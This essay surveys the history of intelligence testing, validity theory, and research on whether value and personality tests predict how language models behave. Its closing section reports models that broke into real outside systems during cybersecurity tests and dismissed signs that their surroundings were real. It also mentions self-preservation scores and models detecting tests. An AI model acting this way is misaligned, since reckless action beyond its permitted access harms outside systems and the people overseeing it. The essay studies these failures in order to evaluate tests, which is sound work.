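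Terman ridiculed the idea that nursery life could matter so much by proposing research on the effects of baby talk and safety pins. His better argument was that identical twins had more similar IQs than fraternal twins, which suggests that heredity affects differences between individuals. The twin comparison can't show that heredity explains differences between classes or nations, whose children grow up in different conditions. Terman also admitted that the tests measured "native ability plus other things", and that it wasn't settled how much the other things mattered. Many of the uses that eugenicists proposed for the tests depended on the answer.

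Lippmann feared that the tests could become an "engine of cruelty" by labeling children as inferior for life. Terman replied that testers didn't abuse the tests, because their profession's rules forbade it. Yet six years earlier, Terman had recommended using them to limit who had children.

### Nations, colleges and the SAT

In *A Study of American Intelligence* (1923), the psychologist Carl Brigham used the army data to rank white Americans above Black Americans and immigrants, and northern Europeans above southern and eastern Europeans. Yerkes wrote in the foreword that Brigham presented "not theories or opinions but facts". The Alicia Patterson Foundation's *Inventing the SAT* recounts that Brigham wanted stricter immigration laws but warned that American intelligence would decline even if all immigration stopped.

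Foreign-born soldiers who had lived longer in the United States scored higher, a sign that the tests might be rewarding English and local knowledge. Brigham concluded instead that earlier immigrants were naturally more intelligent than recent ones.

In 1930 he changed his mind, writing in *Psychological Review* that existing tests could not support comparisons between national and racial groups, and that his own study had been "without foundation". People needed an equal chance to learn the language of a test before anyone could compare their scores. Goddard also recanted his claims about immigrants and Black Americans.

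By then Brigham had helped create another gatekeeping test. Colleges wanted to distinguish able applicants from those who had merely crammed. Some also had worse motives; Columbia's president, for example, adopted an intelligence test hoping to admit fewer Jewish students without an open quota. In 1926 the College Board, which ran entrance examinations for many colleges, introduced the Scholastic Aptitude Test (SAT), developed under Brigham. The Board's manual said that scores could not predict student performance with certainty and warned admissions officers against relying on them too heavily.

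Brigham's retraction didn't end the SAT, and logically it didn't have to, because a test may help predict college grades even if similar tests can't rank nations. But the retraction came seven years after his book, and by then Congress had already passed the immigration law he wanted.

### Did the tests shape the 1924 immigration law?

The Immigration Act of 1924 based its quotas on the 1890 census, which sharply reduced immigration from southern and eastern Europe. In *Yerkes' Army Intelligence Tests*, the biologist Stephen Jay Gould (1981) wrote that congressional debates "frequently invoked the army data". He thought the harsh quotas might never have passed without those data and eugenicist propaganda.

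Mark Snyderman and Richard Herrnstein searched the legislative record in 1983 and found little support for this. In a passage quoted by Econlib (2011), they report that the Act doesn't mention intelligence tests. Test results came up briefly in committee hearings, and once in more than 600 pages of floor debate, where speakers criticized them and nobody defended them. Congress called none of the leading testers. The psychologist Franz Samelson, reviewing Gould's book, also objected that no psychologist had testified, according to Davis (1983). But Rethinking Schools' *An Untold Story of Resistance* says that witnesses often referred to Brigham's book in the House hearings.

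Snyderman and Herrnstein's account is more specific, so it is better evidence of what Congress said. It can't show what members read in private or heard from lobbyists. But Congress had passed immigration quotas by nationality in 1921, before Brigham's book appeared, and hostility to immigrants was widespread. The tests probably gave restrictionists an extra argument for a law that would have passed anyway.

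### Buck v. Bell

Tests had a more direct effect on people in institutions. In 1924 the psychologist Fred Kuhlman wrote that the tests "decide the fate of thousands of human beings every year", according to Facing History and Ourselves' *Racism and Intelligence Test Scores*. Indiana had passed the first sterilization law in 1907, before Goddard brought Binet's scale to America. Mental age later gave officials a seemingly scientific way to decide whom such laws covered.

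Virginia chose Carrie Buck, a young woman in a state institution, to test its 1924 sterilization law in court. On the Stanford-Binet, she had scored a mental age of nine, and her mother had scored under eight. Buck's daughter Vivian was too young for the test, but witnesses who saw her at about seven months old judged her below normal. Buck's lawyer called no expert to dispute any of this.

In *Buck v. Bell* (1927), the Supreme Court upheld the law by eight votes to one. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote, "Three generations of imbeciles are enough." Even on Goddard's scale, Carrie Buck's score made her a "moron", not an "imbecile". Holmes accepted the state's finding that she was feeble-minded without asking how well a mental age identified that condition or whether she had inherited it. Virginia sterilized her that year. Vivian later did ordinary schoolwork and once made the honour roll,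 before dying of an illness at eight.

The army had a test before it had good evidence of what the scores meant. The US government partly reversed this sequence when its 2025 order and memo M-26-04 required neutral language models before there was an agreed test of neutrality.

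## How do testers show that a test measures what it claims?

Until the 1950s, most psychologists judged a test by how well its scores predicted some other measure, which testers call the criterion. For a test of sales applicants, the criterion might be their sales in the first year. *Tracing the evolution of validity in educational measurement* quotes Walter Bingham, who in 1937 defined validity as the correlation between test scores and "some other objective measure" of the same thing. In 1946, J. P. Guilford went further and called a test valid for anything it correlates with.

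This definition suits an employer who wants good workers and doesn't care why the test picks them out. But the criterion may be no better a measure than the test. First-year sales depend partly on the territory a salesperson gets, and a firm that compares honesty scores with recorded thefts misses the thieves it didn't catch. The firm could look for a better criterion, but it would need some way to check that one too.

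Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, imagined a researcher who wants to know whether patients who count the dots in a drawing are "compulsively rigid", and who checks this against a psychiatrist's ratings. The psychiatrist has rated one easy-going patient as rigid, partly because the patient straightened a crooked desk blotter. Straightening a blotter is no better a sign of rigidity than counting dots, so there is no reason to assume that the psychiatrist's rating is more accurate than the test.

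### The 1954 recommendations

In 1950 the American Psychological Association set up a committee to decide what testers should investigate before publishing a test. Its *Technical Recommendations* of 1954 distinguished four types of validity, two of which use a criterion. A test has predictive validity if its scores correlate with a criterion measured later, and concurrent validity if they correlate with one measured at about the same time. A school would want evidence of concurrent validity before replacing dictation with a multiple-choice spelling test.

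A test has content validity if its questions fairly sample a defined set of tasks. A driving test has it if the manoeuvres cover what drivers need to do on the road. Construct validity, the committee's main innovation, matters when a tester wants to measure a quality, such as anxiety or honesty, that no single criterion or list of tasks adequately defines.

### A network of predictions about honesty

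Cronbach and Meehl had worked on the recommendations, and their 1955 paper explains how to investigate construct validity. They argued that a construct gets its meaning from its connections with other constructs and with things people can observe. They called these connections a nomological network, from the Greek word for law. A tester uses the network to make predictions and checks them.

Suppose a firm writes an honesty questionnaire for cashiers. If it measures honesty, high scorers should return the extra money more often when a customer overpays, and colleagues who know them well should rate them as honest. People convicted of fraud should score lower on average than other people. The two groups' scores should still overlap, because some dishonest people have never been caught, and a test that separated the groups perfectly would probably be measuring something else, such as experience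 of prison. Scores should have little to do with vocabulary, and they should stay much the same when the instructions change from "tell the truth" to "make yourself look good to an employer".

Predicting what a test will not correlate with is as important as predicting what it will, as Cronbach and Meehl showed with a hypothetical anxiety test. Its scores correlated .50 with how much students' palms sweated when someone told them they had failed an exam. The test could have been measuring anxiety or academic ambition, since ambitious students would also be upset. But the scores were almost unrelated to social class and career aims, which made ambition an unlikely explanation. They also correlated .45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness and .68 with an established anxiety scale. Anxiety explained the whole pattern better than ambition did, though no single correlation was enough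 to show this.

Correlations with other measures can sometimes put limits on how much of a test's variation comes from the construct. If creativity is by definition independent of knowledge, and a creativity test correlates .40 with a test of arithmetic knowledge, then at least .40², or 16 percent, of the reliable variation in scores has nothing to do with creativity. If the test also correlates .60 with performance on a laboratory problem that requires creativity, then tentatively at least .60², or 36 percent, reflects creativity. Creativity would then account for between 36 and 84 percent of the reliable variation. Cronbach and Meehl preferred a range like this to declaring that the test "is valid".

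A failed prediction may mean that the test is bad, that the theory is wrong or that the experiment was badly designed. Researchers may revise the theory if they then test the new version on fresh data, but institutions have less freedom. Cronbach and Meehl wanted negative evidence about a published test to serve as a "stop sign", and thought nobody should base final decisions on a test until the evidence supported it.

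A test can become more trustworthy than the standard it was first checked against. People first trusted thermometers because the mercury rose when things felt hot. They later trusted thermometers over their own skin, because the readings were more consistent and fitted a theory of heat. Cronbach and Meehl thought the same had happened with Binet's test. Teachers' opinions had once justified it. But by 1955, if three teachers called a child with an IQ of 135 stupid, a psychologist would question the child's study habits or the teachers' judgment before doubting the test. Goddard had given the test this kind of authority decades earlier, with far less evidence.

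The network can also be too loose to rule much out. Psychologists built the "psychopathic deviate" scale of the MMPI, a long personality questionnaire, from the answers of hospital patients diagnosed as psychopathic. Later studies found raised scores among professional actors, pupils whose classmates thought them irresponsible, and Minnesota hunters who had carelessly shot someone. Cronbach and Meehl counted these findings as evidence for the scale because clinicians who knew it would have predicted them, though they admitted that the theory behind the predictions was sketchy. A theory that predicts high scores for both actors and careless hunters might predict them for almost anyone, so its successes would be more convincing if the clinicians had written down beforehand which groups would not score high.

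People also have to agree on what the construct means. If one employer takes honesty to mean not stealing and another takes it to include admitting mistakes, the same evidence may satisfy only one of them. EPIC and its allies made a similar complaint about "objectivity" in GSA's draft contract clause.

### Two traits, each measured in two ways

A questionnaire score depends partly on the trait it is meant to measure and partly on the method. For example, some people agree with almost any statement, which raises their scores on every questionnaire where "yes" earns a point. Scores on two questionnaires may therefore correlate because the questionnaires share a method, even if neither measures the trait.

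In *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (1959), Campbell and Fiske proposed measuring at least two traits by at least two methods and comparing all the correlations. For example, different measures of honesty should agree with each other (convergent validity) and agree less with measures of other traits (discriminant validity).

The table applies this check to schoolchildren's honesty and courtesy. Each trait has two measures, classmates' ratings and a word-association test. The middle column contains invented figures for measures that work well. The right-hand column contains real results that Kelley and Krey published in 1934 and Campbell and Fiske reprinted.

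| Correlation between | Invented figures | Results from 1934 |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty by ratings and honesty by word association | .50 | .12 |
| Courtesy by ratings and courtesy by word association | .45 | .13 |
| Honesty and courtesy, both by ratings | .30 | .74 |
| Honesty and courtesy, both by word association | .25 | .27 |
| Honesty by ratings and courtesy by word association | .10 | .14 |
| Courtesy by ratings and honesty by word association | .10 | .06 |

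In the invented column, the correlations between measures of the same trait, .50 and .45, are well above zero and higher than all the correlations between different traits. Campbell and Fiske also wanted the traits to relate to each other in a similar pattern whichever method the tester used. This is easier to judge with three or more traits.

The real measures failed badly. Classmates' ratings of honesty correlated .74 with their ratings of courtesy, but only .12 with the word-association measure of honesty. The classmates had probably formed a general opinion of each child and let it influence every rating, a tendency psychologists call the halo effect. The two methods should have agreed on which children were honest even if honest children really are more courteous. The word-association measure's low reliability (.38) explains only part of the disagreement, because given the reliabilities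 of both measures, they could still have correlated as high as about .55.

Campbell and Fiske found similar problems in most of the studies they examined. Some of the best results came from 124 first-year clinical psychology students, who rated themselves and were rated by teammates after living together for six days. The two sets of ratings correlated .46 for assertiveness but only .21 for conscientiousness, the trait that later mattered most in hiring.

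### Consequences, arguments and causes

Later writers disagreed about how much the word "validity" should cover. Samuel Messick (1995), in *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, defined it as an overall judgment of how well evidence and theory support both the interpretation of scores and the actions based on them. He thought that every test, to some degree, leaves out part of the construct and measures things irrelevant to it. An honesty questionnaire leaves out part of the construct if it covers theft but not lying. Long, complicated questions would lower the scores of honest people who read poorly, and questions with obviously desirable answers would raise everyone's.

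Messick included the social consequences of testing in validity, but he didn't think every bad consequence makes a test invalid. If a firm's honesty test excludes many recent immigrants because its English is difficult, the harm comes from a fault in the measurement and counts against validity. Messick considered any harm a problem of social policy if a test excludes people because it accurately measures a relevant quality. He also wanted evidence of the benefits a test's supporters promise.

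In *Validating test score meaning and defending test score use*, Cizek objects that Messick's approach combines two incompatible questions: what a score means and whether an institution should use it. Messick had separated them more clearly in *Test Validity and the Ethics of Assessment* (1979), where he treated the meaning of scores as a scientific question and the appropriateness of their use as an ethical one. An institution that uses a test for gatekeeping has to answer both questions, whatever it calls them. Cizek's separation makes it harder to defend a doubtful measurement by pointing to a popular policy.

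Michael Kane proposed setting out the reasoning from a test-taker's answers to the final decision as an argument, and then checking each step. An employer who rejects a cashier for a low honesty score relies on at least four steps:

- The scoring rules give each answer the right number of points.
- The cashier would have scored about the same on other questions of the same kind.
- People who score low on such questions also behave less honestly at work.
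- Rejecting everyone below the cut score does more good than harm.

Strong evidence for one step can't make up for missing evidence for another. A questionnaire's reliability supports the second step but not the third, and a validity coefficient supports the third but doesn't show where to set the cut score. Under Kane's approach, an interpretation is not valid if its supporters leave it vague or rest it on doubtful assumptions.

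The approach depends on someone noticing all the assumptions. Kane illustrated it with a test for placing students in either remedial algebra or calculus, and listed seven assumptions to check. Messick pointed out that the list omitted the assumption that a total score was the right basis for placement. Strength in some algebra skills, he noted, could hide weakness in others. China's standard for chatbots rests on the same assumption, because good answers on one risk can offset bad answers on another.

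Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004), in *The Concept of Validity*, offered a much simpler definition. A test is valid for measuring a quality if the quality exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. A thermometer is valid because temperature exists and makes the mercury expand. On this view, correlations alone don't show that a test is valid. An honesty questionnaire might predict theft because young workers both admit more faults and steal more often, even if honesty had no effect on the answers. Borsboom and colleagues therefore wanted researchers to study how the quality produces the scores.

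Few personality tests could clearly meet this standard, because psychologists know little about how a trait leads someone to choose one answer over another. An employer who only wants to reduce theft could still benefit from a test that predicts it for an unknown reason. But the objection matters when an institution claims to have found a lasting quality. A prediction without a known cause may fail when circumstances change, and its user won't know which changes to watch for.

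### Personality tests in hiring

Employers had used personality questionnaires for decades before researchers collected the evidence on how well they worked. In 1965 Robert Guion and Richard Gottier reviewed 12 years of research from two leading journals. They found it "difficult" to recommend personality measures for most hiring decisions "with a clear conscience". The correlations were weak and varied from study to study.

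Three years later, the psychologist Walter Mischel made a broader attack in *Personality and Assessment* (1968). He found that the correlation between trait scores from questionnaires and what people did was usually between .20 and .30 and rarely higher. He thought behaviour depended heavily on the situation. Part of his evidence came from a study in the 1920s in which Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May gave thousands of schoolchildren chances to cheat, lie and steal. A child who was honest in one situation was often dishonest in another.

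Mischel's critics replied that a single act is a poor criterion because chance affects it so much. Seymour Epstein showed in 1979 that behaviour becomes much more predictable when researchers average it over many occasions. If a trait correlates .30 with each of ten acts that have nothing else in common, it will correlate about .70 with their average. Real questionnaires do worse because they measure traits with error, but a weak link with single acts doesn't prove that a trait is unimportant. Averaging helps an employer predict whether a worker will be punctual over a year, but it is much less help to a bank trying to predict one large theft.

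*Personality and Employee Selection* recounts that research on personality and job performance almost stopped for 20 years after Guion and Gottier's review. Personnel managers, however, went on believing that personality predicted performance, and the review's negative evidence did not stop many of the people who used the tests.

Researchers returned to the subject when they could combine many small studies in a meta-analysis and sort hundreds of traits into the "Big Five": conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness, emotional stability and openness to experience. Barrick and Mount found that conscientiousness predicted performance in every group of occupations they studied (*The Big Five Personality Dimensions and Job Performance*, 1991). Extraversion helped predict it among managers and salespeople. Other traits predicted some outcomes in some jobs, but the estimated correlations were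 below .10.

Even for conscientiousness, the average correlation with job performance was only about .13, or about .22 after correcting for unreliable measures and the limited range of people in the studies. The corrections help a scientist who wants to know how strongly the trait itself is related to performance, but an employer has to decide using uncorrected scores. Barrick and Mount showed that the relationship was real and fairly general, which Guion and Gottier's review had left in doubt, but not that it was strong.

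Hurtz and Donovan (2000), in *Personality and Job Performance*, objected that much of the data in earlier meta-analyses came from tests that were not designed to measure the Big Five personality traits. Reviewers had to decide which trait each older scale belonged to, so an average for "conscientiousness" could include scales that measured something else. When Hurtz and Donovan used only tests designed for the Big Five, their results were close to those of two earlier meta-analyses. This makes it less likely that the reviewers' sorting of scales had produced the relationship between personality and job performance.

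Tests that combine several traits have done better. Researchers have reported coefficients in the .40s for some integrity tests, which employers use to predict theft and other misconduct, although critics argue that statistical corrections inflate some of the highest figures.

### What a coefficient of .30 can decide

A test with a coefficient of .30 can help an employer get about ten more good workers in every 100 hired, but it is a weak guide to how any one applicant will perform. Scores account for .30², or 9 percent, of the variation in performance. The best estimate for an applicant who scores higher than 84 percent of the others is that they will perform better than about 62 percent of them, with a 38 percent chance of performing below average.

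The test is even less useful for finding a rare quality. Suppose that 50 of every 1,000 applicants would steal, and that an employer rejects the 50 with the lowest honesty scores. If the scores correlate .30 with how honest people actually are, and both follow a bell curve, only about 7 of the 50 rejected applicants would have stolen. The employer would turn away 43 people who would not steal and accept 43 who would. This is better than rejecting 50 applicants at random, which would catch two or three thieves, but the test is still wrong about 86 percent of the people it rejects. Rejecting half of all applicants would catch about 37 of the thieves, but it would also turn away about 463 people who would not steal.

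An institution that makes many decisions and can tolerate mistakes in individual cases can justify giving some weight to a test with a validity coefficient of .30, along with other evidence. But that coefficient doesn't justify calling a particular applicant dishonest or guaranteeing that someone who passed is honest. A government that certifies one chatbot for millions of users makes a single decision, so it can't count on its mistakes averaging out as a large employer can.

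### What to ask of a test of an AI's values

Three American professional associations jointly publish the *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, which Bandalos (2018), in *Measurement Theory and Applications for the Social Sciences*, describes as among the most authoritative in the social sciences. The 2014 edition covers evidence about a test's content, how people arrive at their answers, how the parts of the test fit together, how scores relate to other measures, and what follows from using them. Together with the work of Cronbach and Meehl, Campbell and Fiske, and Kane, it suggests that anyone who proposes to certify an AI system's values should provide:

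- a definition of the value that says what would count as a violation, and a statement of the decision that the score is supposed to support
- evidence that the questions and tasks cover the situations in which people will use the system, including the tools and instructions it will have
- evidence that the disposition produces the answers, and not the wording of the questions or signs that a test is under way
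- a reason for the way the test combines results, especially if a good result on one subject can offset a bad one on another
- results from repeated and reworded tests, and from each new version of the system
- agreement between different methods, such as self-report tests and behavioural evaluations, along with evidence that the scores don't simply reflect general ability or a habit of refusing requests
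- predictions, written down in advance, about what the system will do in use, and a comparison with what it then does
- an estimate of how many acceptable systems the cut score would exclude and how many unacceptable ones it would admit, with the harm each mistake would cause
- all the negative results, and a commitment to stop using the test for decisions if they contradict the claim

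## Do tests of an AI's values predict what it does?

Questionnaires about values and personality have so far been poor predictors of what language models do. In several studies, models' answers were related to one another much as people's are, but were only weakly related to the letters, recommendations and advice the models wrote. Behavioural evaluations can predict better if they closely resemble real use, and OpenAI has used one to forecast how a new model's misbehaviour would change after release. But Anthropic's tests before release did not detect the most serious misconduct it later found in its models.

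### The same question in a different form

In *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025) gave 17 models three questionnaires that psychologists use with people. One measures sexism, with statements such as "Women are too easily offended." Another measures racism towards Black Americans, and the third measures how much weight a person gives to moral concerns such as fairness, loyalty and respect for authority. The models answered on numbered scales.

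To check reliability, the researchers made three changes that should hardly matter and counted how many answers stayed the same. When they reworded the questions, most models were about as consistent as the 144 Americans who answered both versions. When they ended the prompt with a question mark instead of a colon, most models kept at least 75 percent of their answers.

Reversing the order of the answer options changed the models' answers much more. Qwen 2.5 7B, a small model, kept only 19 percent of its answers on the sexism questionnaire, which has six options, so a model choosing at random would keep about 17 percent. Larger models usually kept more of their answers, but not on every questionnaire. Gemini 2.5 Pro kept 86 percent on sexism and 62 percent on morality. Jung and colleagues judged the overall reliability to be moderate.

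Changes like these can be large enough to alter a conclusion. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) put 180 questions from international opinion surveys to five models. They varied the order of the options and whether the model replied with a number or in words. These changes in format often moved a model's answers by more than 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is the standard deviation in the answers of people in 15 countries.

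Khan and colleagues also re-examined a report by Mazeika and colleagues that GPT-4o valued human lives differently depending on nationality. The original test had forced the model to choose between lives in two countries. When Khan and colleagues used a four-point scale with no midpoint, GPT-4o again favoured some countries over others. When they offered a "no preference" option, it chose that option every time, for all 11 countries.

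This doesn't show which result is right. "No preference" may be a stock reply the model learned in training, and the forced choices may reveal a lean that would matter if the model had to ration something. Or the lean may come only from the forced-choice format. To find out, someone would have to watch the model ration something.

Early models also tended to agree with whatever they read. In *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023) found that models often agreed both that they were introverted and that they were extraverted. They scored this tendency from about 0, for a consistent person, to 4, for someone who strongly agrees with everything. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 scored 1.5, far above most of the million people in the comparison sample. GPT-4 scored 0.6, higher than 89 percent of those people but still within the human range.

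People's answers to personality questions fall into the five groups of the Big Five because someone who claims to be talkative, for example, will usually claim to be outgoing too. Psychologists can therefore add up those answers and call the total "extraversion". Sühr and colleagues also had each model answer as 100 different personas, short character descriptions that the model adopts on instruction, and looked for the same five groups. No model reproduced them cleanly, so a model's "extraversion" score might be a sum of unrelated things. These models are now old, and newer ones may do better, but a certifier would have to check that a model's answers form these groups before using the total.

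### Sexism scores and reference letters

Jung and colleagues also compared the questionnaire scores with three kinds of work, for the 16 models that could follow the instructions:

- **Reference letters.** Each model wrote letters for "Kelly" and "Joseph", who had the same ages and occupations. The researchers counted whether Joseph got more words like "leader" and "brilliant", and Kelly more like "warm" and "caring".
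- **Housing advice.** Each model recommended neighbourhoods in ten large American cities to people who described themselves as white or Black. The researchers compared how prosperous the neighbourhoods were.
- **Moral advice.** Each model advised on 227 dilemmas, such as whether to report a colleague's poor work. Another model judged which values the advice favoured.

Models with higher scores on the sexism questionnaire did not write more stereotyped letters. For all three questionnaires, the correlations with behaviour were weakly positive or negative. They were negative for sexism and racism, so models that looked better on those questionnaires tended to behave worse. Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, had a low sexism score but wrote the most stereotyped letters of any model.

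Yet scores on the questionnaires correlated with each other much as they do in people. Sexism and racism scores correlated .47, and concern for fairness correlated -.37 with hostility towards women. Campbell and Fiske had warned that two questionnaires can agree simply because they share a method, so these correlations alone don't show that the questionnaires are valid. Jung and colleagues suggest that a blunt statement about women triggers a model's training to reject sexism, while a request for a reference letter doesn't.

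The measures of behaviour also have faults. The published list of "caring" words includes "her" and "him" but not "his". "Her" corresponds to both "him" and "his", so grammar alone raises the count in Kelly's letters. The housing task may partly measure how much a model knows about neighbourhoods. Larger models showed a wider racial gap, and the smallest, Gemma 3 1B, showed almost none, perhaps because it couldn't tell rich neighbourhoods from poor ones.

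Sixteen models is also a small sample. In a sample that size, a questionnaire with a true correlation of .30 with behaviour could easily show anything from about -.2 to .7. So the study doesn't prove that these questionnaires rank models backwards, but anyone who wants to rely on them still lacks evidence that they work.

*Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (Song, Choi and colleagues, 2025) found a similar gap with a better-checked measure of behaviour. The researchers used an existing set of 104 real questions, many of which people had put to chatbots or advice columns, each with five possible replies. Earlier research with 681 people had linked many of the replies to values or personality traits. The researchers calculated how likely each of eight models was to write each reply, and used this to rank the values and traits each model favoured. They then compared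 these rankings with the rankings from the models' questionnaire answers.

| Comparison | Average rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Long and short questionnaires on values | .74 |
| Long questionnaire on values and replies | .31 |
| Short questionnaire on values and replies | .28 |
| Long and short questionnaires on personality | .77 |
| Long questionnaire on personality and replies | .26 |
| Short questionnaire on personality and replies | .11 |

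People's questionnaire scores helped predict which replies they identified with, so the low figures for models don't simply mean that the replies were unrelated to the questionnaires.

Song and colleagues looked for the reason and found that the models could usually identify which quality a questionnaire item measured, but could rarely do so from the real questions and replies. When the researchers rewrote the personality items to make their purpose less obvious, the models' answers became much less consistent. The share of variation explained by the intended trait fell from 49 to 24 percent. For values it fell from 53 to 43 percent, which could be chance. Some of the consistency in the original answers therefore came from recognizing what the question measured, and a certifier could easily mistake that consistency for a stable disposition.

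### Asking about a specific intention

Broad traits predict single acts weakly in people too, as Mischel found. Psychologists predict an act better when they ask about that particular act. People's stated intentions correlate about .47 with what they then do. In *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026) tried asking about particular acts with 11 models and four tasks. A card game measured risk-taking, and a word-association test measured implicit bias. The test for sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear, was whether a model gave in to group pressure. The test for honesty was how well a model reported its own confidence.

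The models answered questions about their attitudes and intentions for the task, such as whether they intended to turn over cards carefully. The researchers ran each model about 54 times per task, varying its instructions and the randomness of its answers, and checked whether runs with a stronger stated intention also showed more of the matching behaviour. They did this both with the questions and the task in the same conversation and with the task in a new conversation, where the model had no record of its earlier answers.

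| Task | Correlation in the same conversation | Correlation in separate conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty | .67 | .53 |
| Sycophancy | .47 | -.07 |
| Risk-taking | .22 | .12 |
| Implicit bias | -.59 | -.66 |

In the same conversation, the average correlation was .40 without the implicit-bias task and .25 with it. The .40 figure is close to the usual result for people. Big Five scores predicted almost nothing, with best correlations of .06 to .07 for honesty, sycophancy and risk-taking.

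The link between models' answers and their sycophancy failed because the questions had been changing the behaviour. A model's responses depend on the text already in the conversation, so its own statement that it will resist pressure influences what it does next. When Kocielnik and colleagues moved the questions to another conversation, the models' answers stayed fairly similar (a correlation of .59), but their behaviour under pressure was uncorrelated with their earlier behaviour (-.02). Behaviour on the implicit-bias task hardly changed (.98), which suggests that it came from training.

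A certifier needs the result from separate conversations. A laboratory would question a model in one conversation, and customers would then use it in millions of others that don't contain its answers. Across all the tasks, only two of the 11 models, Claude 4.5 Haiku and Llama 3.3 70B, kept a clearly positive correlation when the conversations were separate. Qwen 235B's correlation fell from .72 to -.14.

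One model's results are also a poor guide to the next model's. Even in the same conversation, the overall correlation was .75 for Claude 4.5 Haiku and -.53 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an earlier model from the same developer.

The implicit-bias result is stable, but the relationship is inverse. A model produced more stereotyped associations in runs where it stated a stronger intention to avoid bias. Someone who knew this could reverse the score and predict bias fairly well, but a certifier who took the answers at face value would favour the more biased behaviour.

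Giving the models personas made their self-descriptions more consistent across conversations in most cases, but it didn't restore the link between self-description and behaviour for any of the nine models that had lost it. A company that instructs its chatbot to be a frank adviser may therefore change how the chatbot describes itself more than how it acts.

All these correlations compare runs of one model under different settings. A government choosing between vendors needs to know whether scores predict differences between models. Jung and colleagues tested this and got worse results.

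### The best case for questionnaires

The strongest support for personality tests comes from a team led by the University of Cambridge and Google DeepMind. Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues released *Personality Traits in Large Language Models* as a preprint in 2023, and *Nature Machine Intelligence* published a revised version in December 2025 as *A psychometric framework for evaluating and shaping personality traits*. The team tested 18 models, and Cambridge Judge Business School reports that it could reliably measure the personality a chatbot imitates and also change it. According to Jung and colleagues, the tests showed high reliability and validity for eight of the 18.

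So questionnaires don't fail on every model. But the team created its sample by giving the models many personas, and Jung and colleagues point out that the results may depend on the personas chosen. The results also mainly show that a model can keep up a described character. That is useful to a company that wants a chatbot with a warm or terse manner, but a certifier wants to know how the model behaves when nobody has given it a character to play.

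In *‘Personality test’ shows AI chatbots mimic human traits*, from St John's College, Cambridge, Serapio-García makes the more modest claim that the method can check how well a given AI test predicts real-world behaviour. Serapio-García adds that there is no point in making rules without knowing what they measure. Most critics of the questionnaires would accept this argument for validating each test before using it. Khan and colleagues, for example, don't consider such tests fundamentally invalid, but they want researchers to publish their plans in advance so that nobody can pick the format that gives the preferred answer.

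It would also be unfair to hold these tests to a higher standard than the ones employers use. Conscientiousness correlates only about .13 with job performance, and the honesty questions reached .53 even in separate conversations. But the first figure compares different people over months of real work, while the second compares runs of the same model on one laboratory task. Questionnaires cost almost nothing to run, so specific questions could help testers decide where to look more closely, but they are not yet good enough for deciding which model to admit.

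### Replaying real conversations

Behavioural evaluations avoid the problem of self-description, but the tester still has to show that behaviour in the test matches behaviour in use, and few have tried. *Pressure Reveals Character* (2026) scores models on 37 behaviours in realistic scenarios, but leaves it to future research to compare the scores with incident reports and users' complaints. In its results, self-preservation pointed in the opposite direction from the other 36 behaviours on a general factor, so a good overall score could hide a bad result on self-preservation.

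*Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (2026) argues that testing a model by itself can't support claims about a finished product, because the software around the model and the people using it also affect what happens. It therefore recommends that testers report the exact configuration they used and which claims about real use their evidence supports.

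OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) makes the most direct comparison so far. The company takes conversations that users had with an earlier model, has the new model write the next reply, and counts how often it misbehaves. The test resembles real use because real users wrote the questions, and it gives the model fewer signs that it is being tested.

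*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) compares these forecasts with what happened after release for 60 pairs of a model and a type of misbehaviour. The researchers applied the method to GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 after the fact, but they made their forecast for GPT-5.4 without seeing the outcome, so it was a real prediction of the kind Cronbach and Meehl asked for.

Replaying conversations was most useful when behaviour changed a lot. When the rate of a misbehaviour rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5, this method predicted the direction correctly 92 percent of the time. A set of prompts designed to provoke failures did so 54 percent of the time, little better than chance. Such prompts can show that a model is capable of misbehaving, but they don't reliably predict whether it will misbehave more often than the previous model. When rates changed less, replaying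 conversations added little. Assuming that the new model would misbehave as often as the old one was at least as accurate in six of nine categories.

Replaying old conversations can't easily catch rare behaviour. If a model never does something in 100,000 replayed conversations, the true rate could be as high as about 3 in 100,000. At that rate, a service with ten million conversations a day would have about 300 cases a day. Old conversations also can't include uses nobody has thought of yet.

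A certifier outside the company would also lack access to the conversations, which are private. OpenAI has examined a possible substitute by having five of its models write new replies to about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection. It then compared the rates of misbehaviour in those replies with the rates in real use. OpenAI cautions that older public conversations may not produce the same failures, or may produce them at different rates.

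### What Anthropic's tests missed

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. Anthropic concluded that the models had pursued their tasks recklessly and had tended to dismiss evidence that their surroundings were real. They had stuck to their assigned tasks and had not tried to hide what they did.

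This is the kind of outcome record a validation study needs, and it is evidence against the tests. Anthropic wrote that its auditing before release "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". The tests had sampled too narrow a range of situations, and had never included a cybersecurity exercise with no permitted solution and mixed signals about whether it was real.

The tests were also too imprecise to distinguish reliably between two versions of Claude Mythos 5, the model in the most serious incident. Anthropic had trained one version on tasks that rewarded it for accepting failure instead of forcing its way past an obstacle. The version without this training did slightly worse on the company's alignment tests, but the difference was within the normal variation between training runs. Anthropic chose that version because employees found it more usable. The company now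 considers leaving out the training a mistake that probably made the model less safe.

After the incidents, Anthropic built a simulation of a similar situation. Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82 percent of runs, compared with 31 percent for the newer Claude Opus 5 and 33 percent for the newer Claude Mythos 5.1. The simulation clearly separates Mythos 5 from the other two, but Anthropic designed it to reproduce a known failure. Anthropic also warns against relying on the exact rates, because the test software actively tries to provoke bad behaviour and because a model can correctly conclude that it is in a simulation.

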